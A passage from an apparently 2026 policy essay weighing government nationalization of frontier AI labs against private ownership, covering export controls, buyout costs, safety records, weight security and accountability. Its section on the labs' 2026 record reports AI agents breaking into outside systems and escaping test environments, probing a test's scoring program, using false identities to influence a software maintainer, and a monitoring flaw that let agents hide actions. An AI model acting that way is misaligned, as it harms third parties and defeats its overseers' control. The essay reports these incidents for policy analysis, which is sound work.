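The dispute is also weak evidence of how much a government can hurt a lab by refusing its products. Anthropic told Lin that the full ban would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. The D.C. Circuit was skeptical and noted that the company's reported value had since risen above $900 billion. Lin had already answered a similar argument by saying that her injunction had prevented the harm.

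### The order of 12 June

The export-control order took effect much faster. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a license before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, which Anthropic had launched days earlier. Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* traces the letter to the Export Control Reform Act and to a rule that lets the department impose a license requirement by informing a company of it. The order applied to citizens of allied countries and to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Anthropic could not easily sort its users by nationality, so late that Friday it disabled both models for everyone (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

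Amazon executives and reviewers at the National Security Agency had raised concerns about possible jailbreaks, or ways around the models' safeguards, according to Cybersecurity News (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the requirement on 30 June, after 18 days, which was too soon for the courts to settle whether it was lawful. The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* examined its legal basis, so outsiders had to rely largely on Anthropic's description.

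One letter shut off two Anthropic products worldwide within hours, without a vote in Congress or any payment to the company. Anthropic would have been unlikely to recover its lost revenue, because US courts rarely award compensation for temporary regulation. A power this fast would be useful in a real emergency, but a leader could also use it to punish a company.

However, it is mainly a power to stop things. The department could have made a license conditional on changes to the models, and a lab with no other way back to the market might well have agreed. Such bargains would amount to soft nationalization if repeated often enough, but the government would still depend on the lab to do the work.

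### What a full purchase would cost

Just compensation normally means fair market value, which is what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. For a listed company, the share price is the obvious starting point.

Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The shares closed that day at $97.17. At that price, The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* values the company at $1.3 trillion on its outstanding shares and $1.8 trillion fully diluted, which includes shares it may still have to issue, for example to its staff. A government taking over all of Anthropic would have to settle those claims too, so $1.8 trillion is the better guide to the price.

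OpenAI has no share price because it is not publicly listed. Investors valued it at $852 billion in March 2026, and it is reportedly now seeking money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, excluding the new investment.

The table compares the cost of buying both companies with federal revenue, which was about $5.2 trillion in fiscal year 2025. The 30 percent premium in the last row is an assumption, but buyers of listed companies often pay about that much above the market price.

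| Basis | OpenAI | Anthropic | Total | Share of a year's federal revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's March value and Anthropic's outstanding shares | $0.85 trillion | $1.30 trillion | $2.15 trillion | 41% |
| OpenAI's reported target and Anthropic fully diluted | $1.25 trillion | $1.80 trillion | $3.05 trillion | 59% |
| The same, plus a 30 percent premium | $1.63 trillion | $2.34 trillion | $3.97 trillion | 76% |

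The government would borrow the money rather than raise it from one year's taxes. Borrowing $3.05 trillion would add about a tenth to its debt held by the public and, at 4 percent interest, would cost $122 billion a year. The labs' profits would cover little of that at first. Interest on Anthropic's share alone would be $72 billion a year, but the company reported adjusted operating income of $1.6 billion for the first half of 2026. Its revenue had grown by 1,300 percent, so profits may rise quickly, but the share price already reflects that expectation.

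These figures leave out the cost of computing after the purchase. They also leave out Google DeepMind and Meta's lab, which have no share price of their own.

A lawful purchase would take the labs away from the people Ackerman calls oligarchs, but much of the money would go to those same people, whom supporters of nationalization want to weaken. Anthropic's seven founders own about 10 percent of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

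### Why the price would end up in court

Suppose a president announced in January that the government would take over Anthropic in June. The company's shares might fall if investors expected researchers to leave or feared a low payment, or rise if they expected a generous one.

Courts try to set compensation as if the government had not itself raised or lowered the property's price. In United States v. Virginia Electric & Power (1961), the Supreme Court held that the government cannot pay less for a property because its own plan to take it has lowered the value. In United States v. Cors (1949), which concerned a tugboat the government took during the Second World War, the Court refused to make the government pay for a price rise that its own wartime demand had caused.

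To value a lab, a judge would have to estimate what it would have been worth without the threat of a takeover. This would be very difficult because the government also affects the price as a customer and regulator. The government does not generally have to compensate owners for value lost to lawful regulation, so its lawyers would blame any fall in value on new safety rules, while the shareholders' lawyers would blame the takeover. If an order like the one in June came shortly before a purchase, the shareholders would say the government had issued it to lower the price.

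They would also argue about the valuation date. The Paypers reports that prospective buyers put Anthropic's fair value at up to $2 trillion in early October, and that some were considering $1.1 trillion after technology shares fell on 5 November. Two weeks later, its market value briefly passed $2 trillion on its first day of trading. The choice of date could change the price by $900 billion, about a sixth of a year's federal revenue.

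Even a market price reflects only the shares that people trade. The public offering included about 980 million Anthropic shares, roughly 5 percent of the fully diluted total, and nobody knows what the other 95 percent would sell for all at once. OpenAI's value is even less certain, because a private valuation applies the latest investors' price to every share, although those investors often receive protections that ordinary shareholders lack.

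A takeover would be much cheaper after a collapse, which is when Schneier and Sanders propose one. In 2008 the US government took 79.9 percent of the insurer AIG in return for a rescue loan. A judge ruled in 2015 that the government had no authority to demand the shares, but awarded the shareholders nothing because AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan. An appeals court later dismissed the shareholders' claim.

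These disputes would not have to delay a takeover. Congress could let the government take possession at once and leave the owners to sue for payment in the Court of Federal Claims, though the government might then not know the cost for years.

A government could also take only a copy of the weights and leave the company in private hands. It might then owe far less compensation, because the lab could go on selling access to its own copy. The lab might lose one customer if a ministry used the copy internally, but it could lose much of its business if the government released the copy to the public, and the compensation would then be higher.

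### China and the United Kingdom

Chinese law also provides for compensation when the state requisitions property, but a Chinese company has much less chance of resisting. The courts answer to the Communist Party, and the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations to assist state intelligence work. The state can also buy influence cheaply. In 2021 a state-backed investor took a 1 percent stake in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, which came with one of three board seats.

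Anthropic completed the largest stock market listing in history while it was suing the Pentagon. In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted what would then have been the largest listing, by the financial company Ant Group, two days before it was due. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had criticized the regulators in public shortly before. A government with that much power over its companies has little need to buy them, but it loses out later if founders and investors decide to build the next company abroad.

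In the United Kingdom, Parliament can nationalize a company by ordinary statute, and British courts cannot strike the statute down. It can act quickly even when the owner is foreign. In April 2025, when the Chinese company Jingye was preparing to close British Steel's blast furnaces, Parliament passed a law in a single day that let ministers direct British Steel, though Jingye remained the owner. European human rights law would normally require compensation for a full takeover, but it gives governments considerable freedom over the amount.

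Parliament could pass a similar law for Google DeepMind, which is based in London and has belonged to Google since 2014. But Google could move DeepMind's work to California, which the owner of a blast furnace cannot do. DeepMind's models also depend on Google's computers, many of them outside Britain, and Google could cut off access. The US government could use export controls to stop Google from sending the weights to British officials. Britain might therefore pay a great deal and get only the London office and the researchers who chose to stay.

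## Would a government run a frontier lab more safely than a company?

A government lab could wait longer than a company before training or releasing a dangerous model, but it would have its own reasons to hurry. In 2026 the two leading private labs both let their models break into other organizations' computers and then paused some of their most valuable work. Evidence from power plants, hospitals and water utilities gives little support to the idea that public operators are more careful.

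### The case for a government lab

One argument for a government lab is that it would face less commercial pressure to release models. A company that holds back a finished model loses sales, and its investors may object. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, accepts that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. A public lab would get its budget from the legislature, so it could hold back a model for a year without losing income.

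But public agencies also face pressure to move quickly. The evening before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch, in January 1986, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol warned that cold weather could make the seals in its rocket boosters fail. Managers at Thiokol and NASA went ahead, and all seven crew members died. The presidential commission that investigated partly blamed pressure to fly more often. At a government AI lab, the pressure would probably come from the military. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's demands over Claude and go to court, but the director of a government lab couldn't do either for long.

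A government could also pause dangerous work across the whole country. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious rival was getting ahead. A single national project could set one list of dangers that would stop work, and no domestic competitor would gain from the delay. Taking over only one lab would not bring this advantage, and foreign labs would carry on in either case.

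Hastings-Woodhouse would let the president halt any training run immediately. A president who wanted a success before an election could use the same authority to push a run forward, and could dismiss a director who objected.

Supporters also expect a state to guard the weights better, since it has counterintelligence officers, secure buildings and staff with security clearances. But security agencies lose secrets too. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools it had obtained from the US National Security Agency. Criminals or foreign agents then used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which disabled computers in British hospitals.

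The last argument for a government lab is its access to classified information. Officials know things about foreign hackers and rival AI programs that a company does not, which could help the lab judge how much time it has. But wrong intelligence could also mislead it. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, several Manhattan Project scientists later believed that inaccurate assessments of German and Soviet progress had made their project less cautious. She would therefore keep the office that tracks rivals separate from the teams that build the AI, so that nobody could exaggerate a foreign threat to justify going faster.

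A company can get some of this help without changing owners. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Commerce Department's AI testing center examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The center found two previously unknown flaws and combined them with another technique into an attack that worked about half the time.

Expertise is scarce whether a government or a company runs the lab. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that few people understand both AI and auditing and cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. A national project would want to hire many of the people who do understand these risks, leaving fewer outside to check its work.

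### Secrecy and outside critics

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks secrecy would make a dangerous mistake much more likely. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he predicts that only a few dozen people would be responsible for judging whether the newest systems could be trusted. A similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their worries to act on. The White House would hesitate to consult outside scientists because any of them might leak. The people in charge would also want to believe they had not taken huge risks. He expects they would most likely end up with AI that was far more capable than people and had the wrong goals, while believing its goals were right.

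His argument also applies to companies. He guesses that labs typically announce a new capability three to nine months after they first have it, and he expects that gap to grow. But a government can enforce secrecy much more strictly, because a researcher who reveals classified information risks prison rather than the lawsuit a company might bring.

Kokotajlo wants labs to give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models that the labs use internally. He also wants the labs to publish a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe. He thinks this would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem. That range is a guess, but even the low end would be a big improvement on a few dozen people.

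He used to think that openness would make the race worse. He changed his mind because he now believes that rivals are already moving about as fast as they can, and that China's government will find out what American labs are doing anyway. He notes that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. If secrecy does keep valuable methods from rivals, openness would do more harm than he allows. But researchers can study a model over the internet without receiving its weights, so a lab could follow most of his plan and still guard the weights closely.

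### What the private labs did in 2026

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks using software tools. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI says it took another four days to find that its agents were probably responsible.

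The break-in did little tangible damage. But Amodei argues that more capable systems behaving the same way could do much more harm, such as by taking lasting control of large numbers of computers, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed breaches of its own. It had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models gained access to outside organizations' systems, as Diario TI's *Anthropic frena las evaluaciones externas de IA tras incidentes de ciberseguridad* (2026) reported. A configuration error in a supplier's test environment let the models reach the internet, and Anthropic had switched off their safeguards against hacking for the tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames the company's operational security but also the models' motivated reasoning and willingness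 to do harm to complete a narrow task.

A government tester had similar trouble. The UK's AI Security Institute ran 122 hacking tests with various models and found 19 actions outside the permitted scope, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. One agent tried to put malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to influence the person in charge of it. The institute found no evidence of resulting harm. The institute has considerable expertise and no products to sell, but it did not keep the models within bounds after deliberately giving them internet access. One set of tests can't show how a government lab would perform over several years, but these results suggest that commercial haste is not the only reason these models are hard to contain.

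Both companies then stopped some of their work. In the table below, reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data.

| Start of pause (2026) | Company | What it stopped | Length | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in and a new model's hacking ability |
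| Summer | Anthropic | Outside hacking tests and some high-risk training | Several weeks | The three breaches |
| September | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | A research model reached the internet |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks | No incident, according to Anthropic |

OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the new security rules caused significant costs and delays to research, and the new monitoring added an estimated 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it covers. OpenAI expects its staff to pause any activity that triggers a serious alert unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

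These changes did not prevent the September incident, in which a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. During the second pause, OpenAI had its own agents attack its defenses. The agents escaped from their test environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

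On 22 October, the safety groups METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By that date, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. A classified project might have kept both the flaws and the incidents secret.

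Anthropic built a program that blocks a model's attempts to escape from a test and alerts a person. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security work, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. Mills and Sabin (2026) noted in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that the company had previously said it would not need to pause if its safety rules were followed.

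The delay Anthropic announced on 30 November was more unusual because it did not follow an incident. The company moved the start of pretraining from November to January and said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety. It also promised not to use a new frontier model for research on more capable successors until 14 days after training, a rule it calls experimental. Smaller-scale research continued during the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

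### Which way commercial incentives push

Six weeks is a significant delay for a company whose American rivals are rarely more than a few months behind. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up half of it. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. On that estimate, a six-week delay now gives up as much progress as a 12-week delay would have then.

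Competition can also reward caution. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says many recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which he says then become much more interested in adopting the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is frustrated that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, without really arguing for it.

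Outsiders also have to take Anthropic's word for the delay. Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. Anthropic kept releasing the products that earn money, with Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 ten days before its stock market listing.

The same blog gives a good reason to think the delay is real. Anthropic had already mentioned it as a business risk in its October share prospectus, and false statements in a prospectus carry legal penalties. A state lab would not have to publish a prospectus.

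Anthropic has also held back products. Amodei wrote in October that the company had kept Mythos from general release between February and June, and had probably lost much of its lead as a result. In November he said it had paused the general release of some newer models until it improved its filters against misuse (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

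Investors did not punish the company for the November delay. Its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, but MSCI was adding the stock to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy it. The size of the rise is therefore weak evidence of how investors saw the delay.

In 2026, private labs accepted delays of weeks or months, and Anthropic accepted one even though no accident had forced it to. But each company decided for itself when to stop and when it was safe to restart, and neither has shown that it would stay stopped for a year while a rival continued. A government with the only domestic project could do that more easily, but a law that stopped every lab at once would have much the same effect without changing who owned them.

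### Public and private operators in other industries

No state has run a frontier lab, so nobody has been able to compare one with a private lab. The closest evidence comes from industries where public and private operators do the same work under the same rules.

In *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), the political scientists David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro used records from more than 3,000 power plants, 1,000 hospitals and 4,200 water utilities to compare how well public and private facilities obeyed US environmental law. Public power plants and hospitals were 9 percent more likely than private ones to break Clean Air Act rules, and 20 percent more likely to commit a high-priority violation. Public water utilities had 14 percent more health violations under the Safe Drinking Water Act than private ones and were 29 percent more likely to break monitoring rules.

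Regulators were also 20 percent less likely to fine public power plants and hospitals than private ones for breaking the air rules. Konisky and Teodoro argue that a fine has less effect on an agency with no profits to protect, and that a public body can appeal to politicians when it dislikes a rule. A town council may also find it harder than a company to raise prices to pay for new equipment.

This mechanism could well apply to a state AI lab, which would have powerful political allies and no profits to lose. The percentages are much less useful here, because many of the public operators were local bodies with small budgets that had broken settled rules about ordinary pollution. A national AI project would have far more money and attention, and nobody has yet written equally clear rules for frontier AI.

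Around the turn of the century, utilities in the United States sold about half of the country's roughly 100 commercial nuclear reactors to independent power companies. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), the economist Catherine Hausman compared how safety changed at these reactors and at those that were not sold over the same years, using measures such as unplanned shutdowns, fires and workers' exposure to radiation. Safety did not get worse after the sales, and it improved on some measures, even though the reactors produced more electricity.

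Hausman tested whether a stronger profit motive made reactor operators careless, and found that it did not. Her study was not a comparison of public and private ownership, because most of the sellers were already private companies. Regulators set the sellers' prices and let them recover their costs from customers. The buyers sold electricity at market prices, so they earned more from every extra hour that a reactor ran.

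The result depends partly on how reactors make money. A reactor that breaks down earns nothing, so its owner has a direct reason to prevent faults. An AI company will similarly lose customers if its agents delete users' files. But it may lose nothing from a pleasant, reliable model that could help someone make a biological weapon, at least until someone does. Hausman's data also could not show much about the worst accidents, because they are too rare. And the reactors all had a strict regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which keeps its own inspectors at every plant. The embedded evaluators Anthropic has let in have a similar role, but they cannot order the company to stop.

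### When the owner is also the regulator

In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two products. The department had no financial reason to be lenient. If the government had owned Anthropic, the same order would have cut the government's revenue, embarrassed its managers and perhaps taken a tool away from its army, so officials would have had more reason to decide that the danger was tolerable.

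The conflict of interest would be worst if one agency both built and approved the models, as the US Atomic Energy Commission once did with nuclear power. Separate agencies help, but the president can still overrule either one when they disagree. Penalties are also weaker, because a fine on a federal agency moves public money between government accounts.

A regulator can have real authority over a publicly owned operator. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal company, runs nuclear reactors under licenses from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which proposed to fine it about $900,000 in 2020. Oversight of the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons sites is weaker. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board can inspect them and make recommendations, which the department must answer but can reject.

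Hastings-Woodhouse wants a national AI project to have a civilian board that Congress empowers to forbid a large training run or a risky internal use. She thinks the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is perhaps the closest model. The board would judge only technical safety and leave strategy to others, although she concedes that the two are hard to separate. Its independence would also depend on whether the president could remove its members. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed an NRC commissioner, Christopher Hanson, who said he had been given no cause.

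A private lab has a similar conflict when its managers decide whether its models are safe. But the government can act against the lab from outside, as it did in June. If the government owned the lab, outside pressure would have to come from Congress, the courts, the press or foreign states, and secrecy would make it harder for them to know when to act.

### Safeguards for a government project

Hastings-Woodhouse drew on interviews with specialists to propose seven safeguards in case the United States centralizes AI development, though she takes no position on whether it should. Private labs could adopt most of the safeguards.

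| Safeguard | What the project would do | Could a private lab adopt it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Send warnings quickly to leaders and protect staff who dissent | Yes |
| Pauses | Let technical staff stop a training run, and set thresholds for longer halts | Yes, but rivals could continue |
| Board | Require approval from independent experts for dangerous steps | Partly, since a company can later change its own rules |
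| Audit | Check safety methods and estimate the risk separately | Yes, with outside auditors |
| Intelligence and crisis planning | Track rival states and prepare for threats or theft | Only in part, without secret information |
| Verification | Develop ways to check compliance with treaties | It could help, but not negotiate or enforce a treaty |
| Automated research | Limit how far AI may speed up AI research | Yes, but at a competitive cost |

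She models her pause rules on Toyota's factories, where any worker on the production line can pull a cord to stop it. Any member of the technical staff who saw an imminent danger could stop a training run, but longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. The person who carries out a pause order would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people.

Before restarting, the technical team would have to present a safety case to the board. It would also need the board's approval before pretraining, after pretraining, before internal use and before giving the model wider access to other systems. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends requiring a supermajority at these points. She concedes that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025. A project that followed her rules would therefore probably have to stop, perhaps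 for a long time. Its leaders would have to accept that, which would be hard for people whom a government had appointed to win a race.

Private labs already set their own thresholds. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before release for models that could add to existing routes to severe harm, and also during development for models that could create unprecedented ones. In August 2026 OpenAI decided that its Astra model might have reached the higher level for hacking, and kept a significant number of research tasks on hold until it had moved them to more secure systems. The threshold affected the company's behavior, but OpenAI had written the rule and judged its own compliance.

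Dissent would be easier to protect in a private lab than in a classified one, at least with legal support. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes letting staff challenge a decision anonymously through a representative and appeal the result. She notes that existing whistleblower protections might not cover a secret AI project, since they require "a substantial and specific danger" and AI risks are often uncertain. She would protect anyone who reasonably believed that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

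Her limit on automated research addresses a problem that public ownership would not remove. If AI systems made development 30 times faster, people might need to spend at least 30 times as many hours reviewing the work. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a small step toward such a limit, but the company exempts safety and security research and decides for itself what qualifies as such.

### How well labs protect their weights

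The usual standard for judging a lab's security is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government. They identified 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing an employee to tampering with hardware, and defined five security levels according to which attackers a lab could probably stop.

| Security level | Attackers the lab could probably stop | What those attackers might have |
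|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days and $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks and $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and malicious insiders | Ten experts, several months and $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies on ordinary operations | 100 experts, a year and $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 experts, several years and $1 billion |

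RAND first recommends ordinary security measures. A lab should keep its weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, let fewer employees access the weights, and limit how much data anyone can copy out. The highest level of security would need much stricter isolation and more secure hardware. Nevo and colleagues thought that no lab could reach that level soon and that reaching it would require help from national security agencies.

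Labs do not publish independent ratings on this scale, so their levels must be inferred. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it aimed to stop most thieves but explicitly excluded sophisticated state attackers, which suggests a level no higher than 3. UA.News reports that the company now trains sensitive models on isolated groups of computers, has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and is replacing some outside software with its own. These are serious improvements, but Anthropic also delayed its next model, partly to improve its protection against theft, so it probably does not believe that it could stop a determined effort by a leading state.

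By mid-2025, OpenAI had introduced fingerprint scans, offline storage for critical systems and a general ban on internet connections without permission, according to Ferra.ru's *OpenAI усилила меры безопасности на фоне угроз шпионажа*. A year later, its agents got onto the internet from inside its research systems. That is one of the barriers a thief, or a model trying to steal itself, would have to cross, though they would also have to copy out a huge file of weights. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the offline environments it has built since then.

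The strongest argument for government involvement is that it could help protect a lab against the most capable states. The government could screen staff for foreign ties, share intelligence about planned attacks and have NSA hackers test the lab's defenses. A private lab could receive all this help under a contract or a legal requirement. If officials instead moved the weights to a new public lab, they would first have to build equally strong defenses there.

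## Would public ownership give people more say?

Public ownership would give voters an indirect way to remove the people who run a frontier lab, which they do not have now. But secrecy could leave voters with little idea of how well the lab was doing, and people outside the owning country would have no vote.

### Who can remove the people in charge of a private lab

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses three tests of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. Somebody must be able to see what the decision-makers do, demand reasons for it and impose consequences.

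In a private lab, the board of directors can do all this to the executives, so a lot depends on who chooses the board. A nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's directors and can remove them. Under the arrangement Anthropic described in 2023, trustees with no financial stake in the company choose a majority of its board and also choose their own successors. Google's two founders and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg control most of the votes in their companies, so outside shareholders cannot remove them.

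The public has no part in governing OpenAI or Anthropic. Both are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. But under Delaware law only shareholders can sue over that duty, and only if together they own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, at least $2 million worth. The attorneys general of Delaware and California have some power over OpenAI because its foundation is a charity. Someone harmed by a model can sue for damages, but can't ask a court to make the company follow its stated purpose.

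Boards also give way under pressure. OpenAI's board did so when it reinstated Altman in 2023. In November 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, resigned during a national security scandal. Five days later Nvidia's board said it did not intend to bring him back, but it reversed that decision within a week, after President Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the directors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

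Regulators can act when a board does not, as the Commerce Department did in June. But the 350 experts surveyed by the Council on Foreign Relations (2026) named regulatory capture as one of their top concerns. They feared that the labs would gain power over the governments meant to oversee them.

### Who can remove the people in charge of a government project

The managers of an American government project would answer to a cabinet secretary and the president. Congress could require their testimony and documents and cut their budget, and voters could replace the president and Congress. Anyone could request the project's records under the Freedom of Information Act, which covers federal agencies but not private companies.

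However, the act lets agencies withhold classified information and trade secrets, which could cover most of what a frontier lab does. The defense secretary can also restrict reports on some especially secret programs to the senior members of a few congressional committees. Most members of Congress would then know little more than the voters, who would have to judge the project by what the government chose to reveal.

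Courts can be slow to challenge this secrecy. In 1948 an Air Force bomber crashed in Georgia while carrying secret equipment, and the widows of three civilians on board sued the government. The Air Force refused to show the accident report even to the judge, and in United States v. Reynolds (1953) the Supreme Court upheld the refusal. When the report became public decades later, it contained little about the equipment but described poor maintenance at length. The government is also immune from many lawsuits. People can sue it for negligence but not over policy judgments, and a decision to release a model might well count as a policy judgment.

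Elections are a slow check on a technology that changes quickly. A presidential term is long enough for three advances as large as the one from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.2, which took 15 months. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, the month Fable 5.2 came out, but if the labs had already been public, the president controlling them would have stayed in office until January 2029. He cannot run again, so voters could not vote him out. Congress can impeach a president, but the Senate has never convicted one. A British prime minister is easier to remove, because losing a single confidence vote in the House of Commons can bring down the government.

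### The case for public ownership

Schneier and Sanders think the leading labs have failed by their own standards. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic feared unrestrained corporate AI, but market incentives then turned their labs into large corporations that put future investors' interests ahead of the public's. If the companies collapse, Schneier and Sanders would split each of them in two. A national laboratory supervised by Congress would develop the models. The computing would become a utility like water or electricity, with local or regional owners and strict rules on how it balances its charges against the cost of new infrastructure.

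Supporters of public ownership expect it to give the public real influence over the product. A public lab could refuse advertising and train only on properly licensed data. It could also limit training to what seemed worth the cost, and drop the goal of AGI in favor of useful tools. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI labs, although none competes with the leading American labs.

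The plan would suit an ordinary public service, but it is harder to apply to a model that can break into computer networks. Schneier and Sanders want the most important models to be open and transparent, and a government worried about theft or misuse would probably classify them. Some readers of Schneier's blog also objected that they did not trust the current administration to run the labs for the public good.

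In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues for confiscating the AI companies without waiting for a collapse, and for paying their owners nothing. He regards control of AI as a question of sovereignty and says a few rich people now decide how much danger everyone else must accept. He first published the column in October and reprinted it on 2 November with a new introduction, because many readers had mistaken it for a call to rescue the companies.

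His main example is a draft bill that Anthropic supports. By his account, it would let regulators block a model only if it might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. He treats this as permission to cause any lesser harm, which is unfair because ordinary liability law would still apply. But he is right that a company should not have so much influence over the limits on its own conduct. He is also right that people outside the labs can't tell whether the warnings of extinction are sincere or a way to raise the companies' value.

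Ackerman proposes using the Defense Production Act, which would not transfer ownership and might not give the public much more information. It would give the executive branch more control, although Ackerman objects to how deeply the industry is already embedding itself in what he calls the Security State.

### The replies from R Street and the Competitive Enterprise Institute

Two free-market groups argued against public ownership earlier in 2026, in response to Bernie Sanders's plan for a half share and Trump's interest in a government stake. Their arguments apply even more strongly to a full takeover.

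Thierer, writing for the R Street Institute, describes markets as a process of discovery in which companies try different ideas and learn through competition which ones work. Government owners would have to decide for themselves which companies and technical methods to support. He prefers to address the problems AI causes with broad taxes and general regulations.

Competition provides some accountability. A customer who dislikes one lab's model can switch to a rival without waiting for an election, and a government monopoly would take that choice away. But switching only helps customers. If criminals use a lab's model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients can't hold the lab accountable by switching to a rival.

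The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* (2026) objects that the government would be regulator, customer and shareholder at the same time. It predicts that a share in the profits would lead to a say in how companies and whole sectors develop. Its main concern is that AI will become "aligned with political power".

Huang's return to Nvidia gives that fear some support, because President Trump helped reverse the board's decision about who should run the company. But he did it by lobbying the directors, not by voting shares, so the danger the institute describes already exists under private ownership.

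### Standards for judging both

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed standards for organizations such as the World Trade Organization, which make rules for many countries without a world electorate. A frontier lab's decisions also affect people in many countries, though it is a different kind of organization.

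Buchanan and Keohane argue that an institution needs the continuing consent of democratic states. It must also respect basic human rights, provide benefits that no feasible alternative would clearly exceed, and keep reasonably close to its own stated goals and procedures. Outsiders need enough reliable information to check all this and to dispute the terms on which it is held accountable.

| Standard | Private lab | Government project |
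|---|---|---|
| Consent of democratic states | Each state can regulate what the lab sells there | The owning state could proceed without the others |
| Basic human rights | Executives decide which uses to refuse, as Anthropic did with mass surveillance | Officials could lift such limits on their own use |
| Benefit over alternatives | It would have to match a public lab | It would have to match private labs under strict regulation |
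| Faithfulness to its goals | Critics say profit has displaced the founders' missions | Nobody can judge this until the project exists |
| Information for outsiders | Share prospectuses and some incident reports, but many trade secrets | Hearings and records requests, but much classified material |

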